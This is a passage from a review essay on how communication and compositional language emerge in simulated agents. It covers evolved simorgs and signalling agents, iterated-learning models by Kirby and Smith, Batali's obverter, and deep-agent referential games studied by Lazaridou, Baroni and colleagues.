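The main result held up, since fitness rose much faster when simorgs could communicate, but the benefit of learning did not. Learning nearly quadrupled the rate of improvement in the original experiment but slowed improvement in the Sussex version. Noble and Cliff could not find the cause of the discrepancy, but they found that the effect of learning depended on the order in which simorgs took turns. In the original program the simorgs acted in a fixed sequence, so each tended to hear from the same neighbours. When Noble and Cliff shuffled the sequence at every step, simorgs that learned improved about three times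 as fast as before.

Both teams also counted which symbols went with which situations in successful exchanges. The symbols were ambiguous. Some stood for several situations, and some situations had several symbols. MacLennan and Burghardt wondered whether this was because groups of simorgs had developed different dialects. Noble and Cliff ran the simulation four times as long, until the simorgs were about 99.5 per cent genetically identical, and the ambiguity remained, so the whole population was using one inefficient code.

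The scoring was a more serious problem. Posting a symbol earns nothing until another simorg answers it, so the highest-scoring population posts as rarely as possible. Suppose every simorg takes action 3 whatever it observes, unless its own situation is 3, in which case it posts symbol 5. The public symbol is then always 5, its poster is always in situation 3, and nearly every action succeeds. Simorgs act seven times in eight and earn about 87.5 points between births, compared with an average of 12.7 at the end of the Sussex runs without learning. The single symbol in this degenerate code carries no information, but the code earns more points than any other.

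Noble and Cliff saw the complete strategy evolve only in worlds with four or fewer situations, but the population in the larger world also moved towards it. By the end of a run there, the most popular symbol made up 41 per cent of use on average, compared with 12.5 per cent if all eight had been used equally. When they kept eight situations but reduced the number of symbols step by step from eight to one, fitness generally rose faster. So the scoring itself pushed the simorgs towards a smaller vocabulary.

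The lookup table caused another difficulty because it had to store the same rule many times. To choose an action, a simorg needs to know only the public symbol, but its table has a separate entry for each private situation. To answer symbol 7 with action 2 every time, it needs the same response in eight entries. Noble and Cliff suspected that simorgs able to store the rule once would evolve much faster, though they had not tested this. If they were right, the lookup table's lack of inductive bias slowed the simorgs' evolution. MacLennan and Burghardt also tried to evolve messages of more than one symbol and concluded that the step to syntax was "evolutionarily hard".

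### When a call is worth making

Noble and Cliff complained that researchers too often tailored a simulation to produce some behaviour and then reported the behaviour as a surprise. They wanted narrower experiments that varied one factor at a time. *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling in an Artificial World* (Reggia, Schulz and colleagues, 2001) came close to this, with about 11,000 runs of a world of 60 by 60 cells containing food and predators. Agents could see three cells away and hear calls from six cells away, and predators could hear the calls too.

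The genome has only two bits. One determines whether an agent gives and answers food calls, and the other does the same for alarm calls. Every run starts with silent agents. If calls make no difference to survival, mutation alone eventually turns each bit on in about half of the agents, so a share well above or below half shows that selection is acting.

With 20 predators and a few rich food sites, calls were no more common than this baseline in populations of 50 agents or fewer, because callers were usually out of earshot of one another. In populations of 100 or more, about 90 per cent of agents used both calls. Calls could also spread at low densities if agents bred with their neighbours and the young stayed close to their parents. Under those rules, about three quarters of agents used alarm calls even in a population of 25.

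Whether food calls spread depended on how the food was distributed. When Reggia and colleagues divided 1,600 units of food among 4 to 16 sites, almost every agent came to use food calls. When they divided the same amount among 40 sites or more, food calls fell below the baseline, because a call brought competitors to a small amount of food that an agent could easily have found alone. Local breeding could outweigh this disadvantage. With eight sites of ten units each, 32 per cent of agents used food calls if parents came from anywhere, and 89 per cent if they came from the same neighbourhood. Food calls drew callers together, so a caller's nearest neighbour, and therefore its mate, was more often another caller.

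The rule for choosing parents had the largest effect on alarm calls. Two versions of the simulation had the same agents and predators. In one, the program picked two living agents at random and bred from both, so only survival counted. In the other, it picked ten and bred from the two with the most food. Agents that answer alarms spend more time running away and less time eating. Per thousand agents at each time step, predators killed 9 alarm callers and 11.5 silent agents, while 6.5 alarm callers and 4.7 silent agents died of hunger. The callers' slightly lower total death rate was enough for 95 per cent of the population to use alarms when only survival counted, but 4 per cent used them when food stores counted as well.

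In this world one bit controls both sending and answering, so no agent can respond to others' signals without sending its own. Wagner's 2000 simulation separated the two. Its agents could eat only when others were present, so every sender gained by attracting others, whether or not it had found food. When signalling carried no penalty, agents signalled constantly and listeners came to ignore them. Useful food calls evolved only after Wagner penalised signalling.

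### What sixty simulations produced

Wagner and colleagues sorted 60 simulations by whether the agents did anything besides exchange signals and whether a signal had parts that affected its meaning.

| | Signals without parts | Signals with parts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents only exchange signals | 24 | 15 |
| Agents also act in a simulated world | 17 | 4 |

Shared codes appeared easily in all four groups. Most were small sets of unrelated signals, like animal calls. The agents in the simulated worlds had reasons to communicate but little chance to develop grammar, and in the four studies where their signals had parts, the designers supplied most or all of the structure. In one of these, Cangelosi's agents had to approach each of three edible kinds of mushroom in a different way and avoid three poisonous kinds. Their networks had two sets of output units for signals, one of six units and one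 of two. In 7 of 18 runs, the population came to use the larger set to name the kind of mushroom and the smaller to say whether to approach or avoid it, rather like a noun and a verb. Wagner and colleagues note that dividing the units this way biased the networks towards that result.

The survey identifies open vocabulary and syntax as the main gaps. Very few agents could coin new words or build new sentences, and none of the simulations dealt with transformations, such as turning a statement into a question. The survey also criticises the lack of experimental controls and the shortage of studies showing when communication does *not* emerge, with the work of Reggia and colleagues among the exceptions.

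The survey shows that results from one kind of agent may not hold for another. Levin's evolving agents agreed on a code sooner in larger populations, whereas Hutchins and Hazlehurst's networks, which learned from one another, found it harder to agree in groups of 15 than in groups of 5. Wagner and colleagues explain that a large population starts with more variety, which gives selection more to choose from but gives learners more differences to settle.

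### Who was looking for pressures?

Boldt and Mortensen write that deep learning researchers must search for environmental pressures instead of relying on strong biases. Dyer (1994), in *Toward Synthesizing Artificial Neural Networks that Exhibit Cooperative Intelligent Behavior*, described the earlier work in much the same terms. The experimenter sets up an environment from which the agents' interaction can evolve, rather than engineering it by hand, and Dyer listed "What environments will lead to desired forms of behavior?" as an open problem. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the project at Dyer's university planned to add more species, rougher terrain and more complex networks in order to evolve more complex communication. Reggia and colleagues varied almost nothing except the pressures in their simulations.

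One obvious reason for the narrow range of languages is that the agents had few signals. Werner and Dyer's females had eight sounds, the simorgs had eight symbols, and the agents of Grim, Kokalis and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of Communication with a Spatialized Genetic Algorithm*, had two sounds for dealing with drifting food and roaming predators. A deep network in place of any of these agents would face the same limit, and designers still have to choose a channel for deep agents that signal while acting in a simulated world. Boldt and Mortensen's description fits Reggia and colleagues' agents best, since a two-bit genome permits only four kinds of agent. Measuring how much the learner contributes to the narrow range in the other models would require changing only the learner, for example by using the rule-storing simorgs that Noble and Cliff had in mind.

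Some designers left the form of the signal open. Saunders and Pollack gave their agents continuous channels, and the agents evolved to send a regular oscillation and shift its phase when they were near food. In Warlaumont and Olney's (2015) model, the signals are sounds from a simulated vocal tract. Quinn (2001), in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, gave agents no dedicated channel, only sensors that detected how close another agent was. Agents that had to keep a set distance apart evolved a protocol of moving back and forth. Quinn suggests that such signals can begin as ordinary movements that are useful for others to watch, and that the movements then change because of the response they get. Quinn's agents invented their own medium, but they only had to coordinate their movements, so they had no need for a larger vocabulary.

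## Hand-built learners that pass a language on

The simulated animals inherited their signalling rules through their genes. In iterated learning, all agents start with the same abilities and no language, and they learn from other agents' utterances, so the language can change while their inborn abilities stay the same. Hurford, in *Expression/Induction models of language evolution*, compared five such models in which syntax emerged and noted that none of them rewards successful communication. Agents don't change their behaviour based on whether a listener understood them, whereas most deep agents are trained mainly on that kind of feedback.

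### How merging creates a rule

Kirby's model in *Syntax Without Natural Selection* (2000) belongs to this family and is one of Boldt and Mortensen's two examples of the older work. Kirby claims that compositional syntax inevitably emerges when agents learn to communicate by observation, with no natural selection and no notion of function in the program. Each meaning combines an action, an agent and a patient, as in "John loves Mary". From time to time, the program replaces one of the ten simulated agents with a newborn that knows nothing and learns by listening to its two immediate neighbours. According to Hurford, one run lasted 5,000 births, or 500 replacements of the whole population, and the model's final grammar expressed 100 meanings using 11 rules, with ten for words and one for combining them.

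Kirby's *Learning, Bottlenecks and Infinity* describes a simpler version with one speaker and one hearer. The program picks a meaning at random, and the speaker produces a string for it, inventing one if its grammar has none. The hearer learns from the string and its meaning, and so does the speaker if it invented the string. After 50 meanings, the program deletes the speaker, makes the hearer the new speaker and adds a new hearer with an empty grammar.

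The hearer first stores each whole utterance as a separate rule. It then searches its grammar for pairs of rules that a more general rule could replace. Suppose it hears "tikamo" for "the dog chases the cat" and "tikalu" for "the dog chases the bird". The meanings differ only in which animal is chased, and the strings differ only in their last two letters. The hearer replaces the two rules with a general rule that "the dog chases X" is "tika" followed by the word for X, and adds two words, "mo" for the cat and "lu" for the bird. This doesn't save any rules yet, because three have replaced two.

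It then hears "rekamo" for "the fox chases the cat" and "rekati" for "the fox chases the dog". The same step produces a rule for the fox, "reka" followed by the word for X, with a separate list containing "mo" for the cat and "ti" for the dog. Since "mo" means the cat in both lists, the hearer merges them. The rules for the dog and the fox now differ only in the chaser and in "ti" against "re", so one rule can replace both: the word for the chaser, then "ka", then the word for the chased. Since "ti" now means the dog in both the list of chasers and the list of the chased, the hearer merges those lists as well.

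| Stage | Rules in the grammar | Meanings it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Two utterances heard | 3 | 2 |
| Four heard, before merging | 6 | 4 |
| After merging the two lists of the chased | 5 | 6 |
| After the general rule and the second merge | 5 | 16 |

The 16 meanings include animals that chase themselves. In Kirby's own example, which uses English words, the learner can also produce 16 utterances after hearing four.

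In a new language, the first resemblance between strings arises by chance. The invented strings are one to three random letters long, and two of them begin with the same letter about once in 26 times. Once a rule exists, it is more likely to be passed on than a single whole-sentence entry. In a world of 100 meanings, each meaning has about a 39 per cent chance of appearing in 50 random utterances, so most whole-sentence entries disappear in the next generation. A rule that covers 20 meanings applies to about ten of the 50 utterances, which gives the next hearer plenty of evidence to reconstruct it.

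The program also specifies what a speaker does with a partial grammar. To express "the fox chases the hen", a speaker that has the general rule but no word for a hen invents only that word and puts it in the right place. Kirby thought it implausible that the speaker would invent a whole new string, since an English speaker who sees a new object would not make up a new sentence for it. Invention in this program therefore always keeps a language's existing structure but never adds to it.

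Kirby ran the program with between 12 and 448 possible meanings. Early in one of the largest runs, the speaker had 43 rules, nearly all of them pairing one whole meaning with an arbitrary string such as "ttm" or "nx", and could not express most of the possible meanings. The grammars grew as more meanings acquired strings, then shrank abruptly as they came to cover every meaning. By the end of a run with five actions and five objects, the grammar consisted of one sentence rule, five words for objects and five for actions. A larger set of meanings delayed this change but did not prevent it.

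These languages have something like nouns and verbs, but Hurford points out that the program builds the distinction into the meanings, with one class of terms for objects and another for actions. The grammars mostly reproduce that division. In another version of the model, agents could embed one statement in another, as in "Pete knows that John loves Mary", and they came to express an unlimited number of meanings with 17 rules. Seven of the twelve letters in one population's string for that sentence meant nothing on their own. They were remnants of old random strings that had become obligatory parts of a rule.

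*Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2001) applied the same approach to irregularity. When some meanings came up much more often than others and speakers preferred shorter strings, frequent meanings could keep short irregular forms while the rest of the language became regular. Dowman and colleagues later found the same pattern in their Bayesian learners.

### The transmission bottleneck

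In these models, a transmission bottleneck can arise at several points between one agent's grammar and the next agent's. Hurford calls the bottleneck semantic when speakers never express some of the meanings, and a production bottleneck when a speaker who knows several forms for a meaning uses only some of them. A learner may also ignore part of what it hears.

These bottlenecks have different effects. In an imaginary community whose language is just a list of words, if every speaker tells every newcomer every word it knows for every concept, the first generation's words last forever and the vocabulary never changes. If speakers use only one of their words for each concept, synonyms gradually disappear. If some concepts go unmentioned for a generation (a semantic bottleneck), their words die out and several speakers may invent replacements, so synonyms multiply. When meanings have structure,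 a semantic bottleneck has a further effect, because a learner who has to express something new may be able to apply a rule instead of inventing a string.

Brighton's *Compositional syntax from cultural transmission* (2002) put this advantage into mathematical form, and Smith, Kirby and Brighton, in *Iterated Learning*, give a shorter version. Suppose a meaning has F features with V possible values each, and a learner hears R utterances about objects picked at random. In a holistic language the learner can reproduce only the strings it has heard. In a perfectly compositional one, it can express any meaning whose feature values it has heard at least once, in whatever combination. If every possible meaning belongs to exactly one object, the expected share of the language that survives a generation is

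holistic: 1 − (1 − 1/V^F)^R

compositional: [1 − (1 − 1/V)^R]^F

Smith and colleagues define the relative stability of compositional language as the second share divided by the sum of the two. A value of 0.5 means that neither kind of language has an advantage. Three features with five values each make 125 meanings, for which the formulas give the following figures.

| Utterances heard | Holistic share surviving | Compositional share surviving | Relative stability |
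|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 30% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 8% | 71% | 0.90 |
| 25 | 18% | 99% | 0.84 |
| 64 | 40% | 100% | 0.71 |
| 288 | 90% | 100% | 0.53 |

A learner who hears 64 utterances encounters about 40 per cent of the 125 meanings. After five generations of such learners, about 1 per cent of an original holistic vocabulary would remain, while a compositional language would pass through almost unchanged. The compositional language's advantage depends on the meanings as well as on the bottleneck. If the meanings varied along a single feature with 125 values, the two formulas would be identical. Smith and colleagues also found that, when the number of objects is fixed, too many features and values remove the advantage, because few objects then have anything in common.

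The calculation assumes that learners make the best possible use of the structure they hear. It shows that a compositional language would last, but not how one could arise. Brighton and others ran simulations to study that. Kirby describes one by Brighton in which each learner builds a finite-state transducer, a device that converts the features of a meaning into letters one step at a time. In early generations the transducers were large and left many meanings without an expression. In later ones they were small and covered every meaning, with a separate string of letters for each feature value.

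Smith, in *Learning biases and language evolution*, tested the bottleneck with a small neural network. There were 125 possible meanings, again with three features of five values, and the world contained 31 objects with different but closely related meanings. Signals were strings of up to three letters from an alphabet of ten. Each generation was a single agent, the first agent chose its signals at random, and a run lasted 200 generations. When learners observed the previous agent's entire language, the final languages in 1,000 runs were as holistic as the initial ones. When learners observed about 60 per cent of it, the languages in 100 runs became highly compositional. Smith measured compositionality with the correlation that deep learning researchers now call topographic similarity.

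The learner was the same in both conditions, so its bias cannot explain the difference. With complete exposure it memorised the random strings. Smith and colleagues ran the same network in several kinds of world and found that a few languages became compositional without a bottleneck, but only where the objects were closely related. In those worlds, an accidental resemblance between two signals sometimes spread to others. With a bottleneck of 40 per cent, highly compositional languages were common after 50 generations, and more common when the objects were closely related than when their features were random. Some languages in the worlds with random features remained only partly compositional, with rules for some features and unpredictable strings for others.

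The bottleneck can also be too tight or too loose. Hurford notes that learners who hear too little have nothing to generalise from, while simulations in which learners hear a great deal may run for millions of generations without producing syntax. In Kirby's account, compositional language emerges faster as learners hear less, up to a limit.

In the simulations, limited evidence causes languages to become structured. This turned around a well-known argument in linguistics by Noam Chomsky and his followers, who reason that children hear too little to work out a grammar, so much of it must be inborn. Zuidema's *How the poverty of the stimulus solves the poverty of the stimulus* explains that each generation learns from the previous generation's output, so languages can adapt to the particular learners who acquire them. A child therefore faces a grammar that many earlier children have already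 learned from incomplete evidence, rather than an arbitrary one. Brighton, Smith and Kirby (2005), in *Language as an evolutionary system*, still accept that humans must have some inborn capacity for language, but leave open how much.

### Eighty-one ways to learn

Smith next kept the bottleneck fixed and changed the learner. The learner is a network with one set of nodes for meanings and another for signals, and every meaning node is connected to every signal node. Each whole meaning has a node, and so does each part of a meaning, so a red circle activates "red circle", "red" and "circle". The signal "ab" activates nodes for "ab", for an initial "a" and for a final "b". When the learner observes a red circle with the signal "ab", it adds 1 to each connection between two active nodes, subtracts 1 where only one of the two is active, and leaves the other connections unchanged.

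To speak, the agent considers every possible signal and every way of dividing the meaning and the signal into matching parts. It adds up the relevant connections and sends the signal with the highest total. In the version by Smith and colleagues, each connection is weighted by the share of the meaning it covers, so dividing the meaning and signal into two parts has no automatic advantage over leaving them whole.

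Suppose the learner hears "ab" for a red circle and then "ac" for a red square. The connection between "red" and the initial "a" has gone up twice, to 2. The connections between "circle" and the final "b", and between the whole meaning "red circle" and the whole signal "ab", have each gone up once, to 1. For a red circle, "ab" scores 1 as a whole signal but ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 as two parts, so the agent will produce it from its parts. If the agent also learns a letter for blue, it can produce a signal for a blue circle without ever having heard one.

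Smith then replaced the rule for changing connections. A rule needs four numbers, which Smith labelled as follows:

- α, the change when the meaning node and the signal node are both active;
- β, the change when only the meaning node is active;
- γ, the change when only the signal node is active;
- δ, the change when neither is active.

Each number could be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3⁴ = 81 rules. The rule described above has α = 1, β = γ = −1 and δ = 0. Every rule faced three tests. In the acquisition test, a single agent observed each signal of a perfectly compositional language once and had to reproduce them all. In the maintenance test, the first agent spoke such a language, and each later generation saw about 60 per cent of it. The compositionality score had to stay above 0.95 throughout ten runs of 200 generations. In the construction test, the first agent spoke at random, and the score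 had to rise above 0.95 in all ten runs.

| Acquired a compositional language | Maintained it | Constructed one | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 63 |
| Yes | No | No | 16 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |

The 16 rules in the middle row matter most for the argument about bias. An agent using one of them can learn a compositional language from complete evidence, but a chain of such agents loses that language and never develops one of its own. The bottleneck was the same for all 81 rules, so it does not produce structure without a suitable learner.

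Only the two successful rules satisfy α > β, δ > γ and α > δ. The last two inequalities require α > δ > γ. Since each parameter can only be 1, 0 or −1, α must be 1, δ must be 0 and γ must be −1, while β can be 0 or −1.

Each inequality corresponds to a preference. Suppose an agent observes "ba" with a red circle. If α > β, the connection between the red circle and "ba" strengthens relative to the red circle's connections to other signals, so the agent tends to keep using "ba" for red circles and avoid synonyms. If δ > γ, the connection between a blue square and "ba" weakens relative to the blue square's connections to other signals, so the agent tends not to use "ba" for blue squares and avoids homonyms. Together, these two preferences favour a one-to-one mapping between meanings and signals. If α > δ, the agent favours connections between parts of meanings and parts of signals. For example,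 hearing "ac" for a red square raises the connection between "red" and the initial "a" by α, but changes the connection between "red circle" and "ab" only by δ.

Only two of the 81 rules succeeded, but this does not show how rare suitable learners are, because nothing suggests that the learning rules of brains or other networks are spread evenly across this grid. The tests were also strict, since a rule that succeeded in nine runs out of ten failed. Smith gave all 81 learners nodes for the parts of meanings and signals, so the experiment does not show how a learner comes to see a red circle as something red and something circular.

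Smith looked for the same preferences in six earlier models of the cultural evolution of linguistic structure. Two were by Batali, one by Hurford, one by Kirby, one by Kirby and Hurford together, and one, from 1995, by Hare and Elman. Structure emerged in all of them except Hare and Elman's.

| Model | Type of learner | Structure emerged | Bias against synonyms | Bias against homonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
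| Hare and Elman, 1995 | Network from meanings to signals | No | Yes | No |
| Batali, 1998 | Network from signals to meanings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hurford, 2000 | Rules | Yes | Yes | Unclear, though homonyms are unlikely |
| Kirby, 2002 | Rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kirby and Hurford, 2002 | Network from signals to meanings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Batali, 2002 | Stored examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |

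The direction of the network explains the difference in the first row. A network that maps meanings to signals gives each meaning a single signal, which rules out synonyms, but it can give two meanings the same signal. A network that maps signals to meanings cannot give one signal two meanings, and its speakers avoid synonyms if they always choose a signal in the same way. Rule learners and example learners reach the same result by other means. Kirby's rule learner, for instance, ignores an utterance if its grammar already gives that string a meaning.

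Hare and Elman's model is a weak control, however. Hurford classes it as a study of historical change in mature languages, so it differs from the others in its purpose and starting point as well as in its bias. Smith's 81 rules provide better evidence because he changed only the learner.

Smith cites experiments in which children assume that an object has only one label. To explore where such biases come from, Smith made the learning rule hereditary in *The Transmission of Language* (2003) and let natural selection act on it. Selection did not reliably produce the biases that lead to a useful language, and Smith concluded that they may have come from general-purpose learning or from abilities that evolved for something else.

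### The obverter

Among hand-built agents, Batali's from 1998 are the most similar to today's deep agents. According to Hurford, each one is a recurrent neural network that reads a string one character at a time and outputs a meaning as ten values, six for a predicate such as "happy" and four for a person such as "you". The network only maps strings to meanings, so it can interpret strings but not produce them.

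Batali had the network produce messages by using its ability to interpret them. The speaker tries each of the four characters of the alphabet on its own network, picks the one that brings the output closest to the intended meaning, and adds it to the message. It then repeats the test for the next character. This method, later known as the obverter, assumes that the listener's network is similar to the speaker's, so the speaker sends the message that its own network would interpret best.

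Suppose, to simplify, that a meaning has only two output values and the targets are 1 and 0. If "a" would give 0.7 and 0.6, the squared error is 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45. If "b" would give 0.6 and 0.2, the error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. If "c" and "d" have larger errors, the speaker sends "b" and chooses the next character the same way. An eight-character message takes 32 such trials, while comparing all possible eight-character strings would take 65,536. However, this method can miss the best string, because the best first character is not always the one that string starts with.

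The agents take turns speaking and listening, and no agent is ever removed. After hearing a string, the listener adjusts its connections so that the string produces the meaning the speaker intended. Even an untrained network responds to any character in some way, so an agent can always produce a string, and it invents words by the same process it uses to say them. The languages became compositional, but some words were split into two separate pieces because the speaker chooses whichever character is best at each moment.

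The bottleneck affects networks differently from rule learners. When a rule learner has no expression for a meaning, it applies a rule or invents a string. A network gives its nearest answer, and may confuse the missing meaning with one it has already learned. The bottleneck that made Kirby's languages more expressive could therefore make a network's language more ambiguous. Each of Batali's listeners saw 90 per cent of the meanings, which Hurford calls a very weak bottleneck. Hurford left open how tight a bottleneck networks can handle, which matters for iterated learning with deep agents.

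Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018) applied the method to deep agents in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning from Raw Visual Input*. Batali's agents received each meaning as a ready-made list of features, but these agents saw only the pixels of pictures of coloured shapes. Each agent used one network to process a picture and another to read a message, and combined their outputs to estimate how likely the message was to fit the picture. The speaker built its message one symbol at a time, choosing the symbol that most increased its own estimate. The listener saw its own picture and judged from the message whether both pictures showed the same kind of object. Only the listener learned from the round, by ordinary supervised training, and the agents then swapped roles.

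This arrangement avoids the problem of training through discrete symbols because the speaker's weights do not change while it speaks. It needs neither REINFORCE nor Gumbel-softmax, and no exact error passes from one agent to the other. Choi and colleagues found recurring patterns for colours and shapes in the messages, and the agents could also communicate about combinations missing from their training. They described the languages as having compositional properties, given the right pressure from the environment.

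The obverter shows that biases are hard to sort by type of network. It is a rule, set by the designer, for how speakers choose their words, and it favours a one-to-one code for the reasons in Smith's table. It works the same way in a tiny network from 1998 and in a deep one, so a deep agent trained with it has a hand-built bias that one trained with REINFORCE lacks.

### What the designers supplied

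De Beule and Bergen, in *On the Emergence of Compositionality*, object that the experimenters built the outcome into such models. If learners are programmed to look for generalisations and shorten their grammars, they argue, a compositional language will evolve because that is what the experimenter believes a language should be like. They would prefer to explain shorter grammars as a by-product of agents trying to understand one another.

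The details of the programs give this objection some force. Hurford compares Kirby's learner to an obsessively tidy librarian who rearranges the whole collection after every returned book. Hurford's own model goes further, with agents that learn a general rule from a single example. They also know in advance that a sentence about Fiona singing should contain the words for "Fiona" and "sing", so they only have to invent the word order. They usually develop a syntax in fewer than 100 births. *Social Transmission Favours Linguistic Generalization*, the paper that introduced this model, lists the ability to infer general correlations between meanings and sounds among its ingredients.

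Looking back in 2017, Kirby gave two reasons to doubt that the learners simply expressed what their designers had put into them. First, very different learners, from neural networks to rule inducers, converged on the same kind of language. Second, changing the size of the bottleneck or the structure of the meanings changed the result, so the outcome did not depend on the learner alone.

Smith's findings weaken the argument from variety. The learners work differently, but all the successful ones in Smith's table seem to prefer one-to-one codes, and all can connect parts of meanings with parts of strings. We would therefore expect their results to agree if these shared biases were largely responsible. The argument from the bottleneck is stronger, since Smith's network, with the same bias in both conditions, produced holistic languages under full exposure and compositional ones under partial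 exposure. This argument holds for learners like Smith's, which always send the highest-scoring signal. In a Bayesian chain of samplers, a tighter bottleneck would change only how fast the language approaches the prior.

De Beule and Bergen also object that in several of the models, though not Kirby's from 2000, a sentence cannot distinguish "Jack kisses Mary" from "Mary kisses Jack" unless each person has one name as the kisser and another as the kissed. They add that compositional languages take hundreds or thousands of generations to evolve in the simulations, usually with one teacher and one pupil, whereas creoles and new sign languages have developed within a generation or two. Hurford reports that one run of Kirby's model with a single teacher took nearly 8,000 births, while others took as few as 30, and considers these times almost impossible to interpret because the simulations simplify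 so much.

De Beule and Bergen tested their alternative with five agents who lived for the whole simulation and described scenes to one another. Five kinds of event and five people made 50 structured topics, such as Mary kissing someone, and ten simple ones, such as Mary alone. Every word had a strength between 0 and 1. When a hearer understood an utterance, it raised the strength of each word used from s to 0.2 + 0.8s and lowered the strength of each competing word from s to 0.8s. If two competing words both started at 0.5, the one used would rise to 0.6 and the other would fall to 0.4. A word for a whole event competed with the separate words for its parts.

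The outcome depended on the share of topics that were structured. When no more than about a fifth were, the agents settled on a compositional language in which ten words and their order covered all 60 topics. When every topic was structured, they settled on a holistic one. Between these extremes they failed to develop a reliable language. A compositional language also emerged in a version where half of the topics were structured but agents ignored those until they succeeded in 70 per cent of their exchanges about the simple ones. De Beule and Bergen suggest that children might go through similar stages.

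De Beule and Bergen conclude that nothing in their agents' design favours compositionality. Yet a speaker who knows a word for kissing but none for Mary invents a word for Mary alone, as in Kirby's program, and also has built-in slots for marking who does what by word order. The agents then learn the words in isolation from the simple topics, whereas Kirby's learners never hear words in isolation. De Beule and Bergen removed the drive to shorten the grammar but kept an opportunity to combine words. Hurford thought that in every successful model, either the way agents produce utterances or the way they learn must at least allow compositional rules to arise, though it need not force them to.

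The learners in Kirby's and Smith's simulations have soft biases towards reusable parts, but they can also learn languages without them. Kirby's rule learner can store any list of unrelated strings, and does so at the start of every run. Smith's networks can memorise a holistic language and will keep it for 200 generations if they hear all of it. The biases had little effect until the experimenters limited what each learner could hear. The experimenters therefore had to search for the pressure under which structure appears, which Boldt and Mortensen regard as the special task of deep learning researchers.

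Modellers still decide how much agents should regularise. In *Agent-based models for the evolution of morphological alternation patterns*, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) simulated up to hundreds of agents with vocabularies of hundreds or thousands of realistic word forms, and gave them several procedures for compressing their vocabularies into more regular ones. They wanted to explain forms that a bottleneck should remove, such as "went", the past tense of "go". In their model, such a form can spread because agents adopt what they hear from others with some probability, even though it makes the language neither easier to learn nor more useful. They estimate that a similar mixture of two verbs in the Italian for "go", *vado* but *andiamo*, goes back nearly 1,500 years.

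## What deep agents invent when only success is rewarded

Researchers can inspect the biases of Kirby's and Smith's learners directly, because the designers wrote the learning rules. Deep agents that learn only from success also have biases, but researchers can find them only by training the agents and examining the resulting codes. Six studies that shaped this work, published between 2016 and 2020, share many methods and assumptions because Marco Baroni co-wrote all of them with colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory.

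### A guessing game with photographs

*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) describes a game between two agents, a sender and a receiver. The game used photographs of 463 everyday things in 20 categories, such as cats, apples and cars. In each round the program drew photographs of two different things and made one the target. A network already trained to classify photographs turned each picture into a list of numbers. The sender got both lists, with the target first, and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver got the symbol and the two lists in random order, and had to pick the target. If it picked correctly, both agents earned a reward of 1. They learned by REINFORCE.

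Lazaridou and colleagues compared two designs for the sender. One was an ordinary network that could combine the two pictures in any way, and the other used filters to compare them feature by feature. Both won at least 99 per cent of test rounds. The ordinary sender used only two symbols even when it had 100, whereas the sender with filters used 38 or 58, depending on how the program described the pictures.

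To see whether the symbols had recognisable meanings, the team grouped the 463 things by the symbol the sender used most often for each, and measured the share of things that belonged to the most common category in their group. This share was about 20 per cent for the ordinary sender, whose two symbols roughly separated living from non-living things, and up to 46 per cent for the comparing sender. These figures were 15 and 27 percentage points above chance.

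Both senders played the same game, so the difference between their codes came from their networks. Lazaridou and colleagues point out that the ordinary network can represent everything the comparing one can, which makes this a soft bias. The designer's choice of network changed the code even though nobody built in a preference for any particular code.

In a second version, the agents saw different photographs of the same two things. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. Lazaridou and colleagues hoped this would force the agents to communicate about dogs in general. The symbols matched the categories slightly better, at 45 per cent instead of 41 for one pair of agents.

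Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both versions with the comparing sender and trained each from 100 random starting points. The agents succeeded in 96 runs with the same photographs but only 19 with different ones. Bouchacourt and Baroni then measured how similar each agent's internal representations of every two pictures were, and correlated these similarities between the agents. In the successful runs with the same photographs, the correlation was 0.98, but each agent's similarities had a correlation of only 0.33 with those between the original lists of numbers. For example, the agents represented two similar avocados as dissimilar, but a cabin in a field and a telephone as almost identical.

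Next, they replaced the pictures with lists of random numbers. The table shows the percentage of rounds that the best agents won, where guessing would win 50 per cent.

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

Random numbers don't depict anything, so the agents can't have been naming things. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target and the distractor, the sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of the random pairs. The symbols seem to have worked like "the brighter one", which describes a picture only in relation to the other. A high success rate is therefore no evidence that the symbols name categories. The agents may still have used categories when they had photographs, since Lazaridou and colleagues had found symbols that followed categories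 better than chance.

Adding more candidates does not remove the problem. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) studies a game in which the receiver must find the target among 128 images. Agents could still win by turning low-level details of each image into an arbitrary fingerprint.

### Long messages for common meanings

Human languages tend to give common words short forms, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether deep agents do the same. A sender had to name 1,000 inputs for a receiver. The most common input came up 13 per cent of the time, and the rarest a thousand times less often. Messages could be up to 30 symbols long, including one that marked the end. Both agents were recurrent networks, and they learned only from how well the receiver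 identified the input.

The table shows the average length of a message, counting common inputs more heavily. The shortest possible code assigns the shortest messages to the most common inputs. "Random typing" means hitting keys at random until the end symbol comes up, and rejecting any message already in use.

| Symbols available | Shortest possible code | Random typing | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
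| 5 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 27.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 11.3 | 26.7 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 21.3 | 29.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 29.7 | 30.0 |

The 1,000 most common English words average 3.7 on the same measure. The agents' messages came close to the limit, and with 5, 10 or 40 symbols the most common inputs got the longest messages. Chaabouni and colleagues knew of no human or animal system with this pattern.

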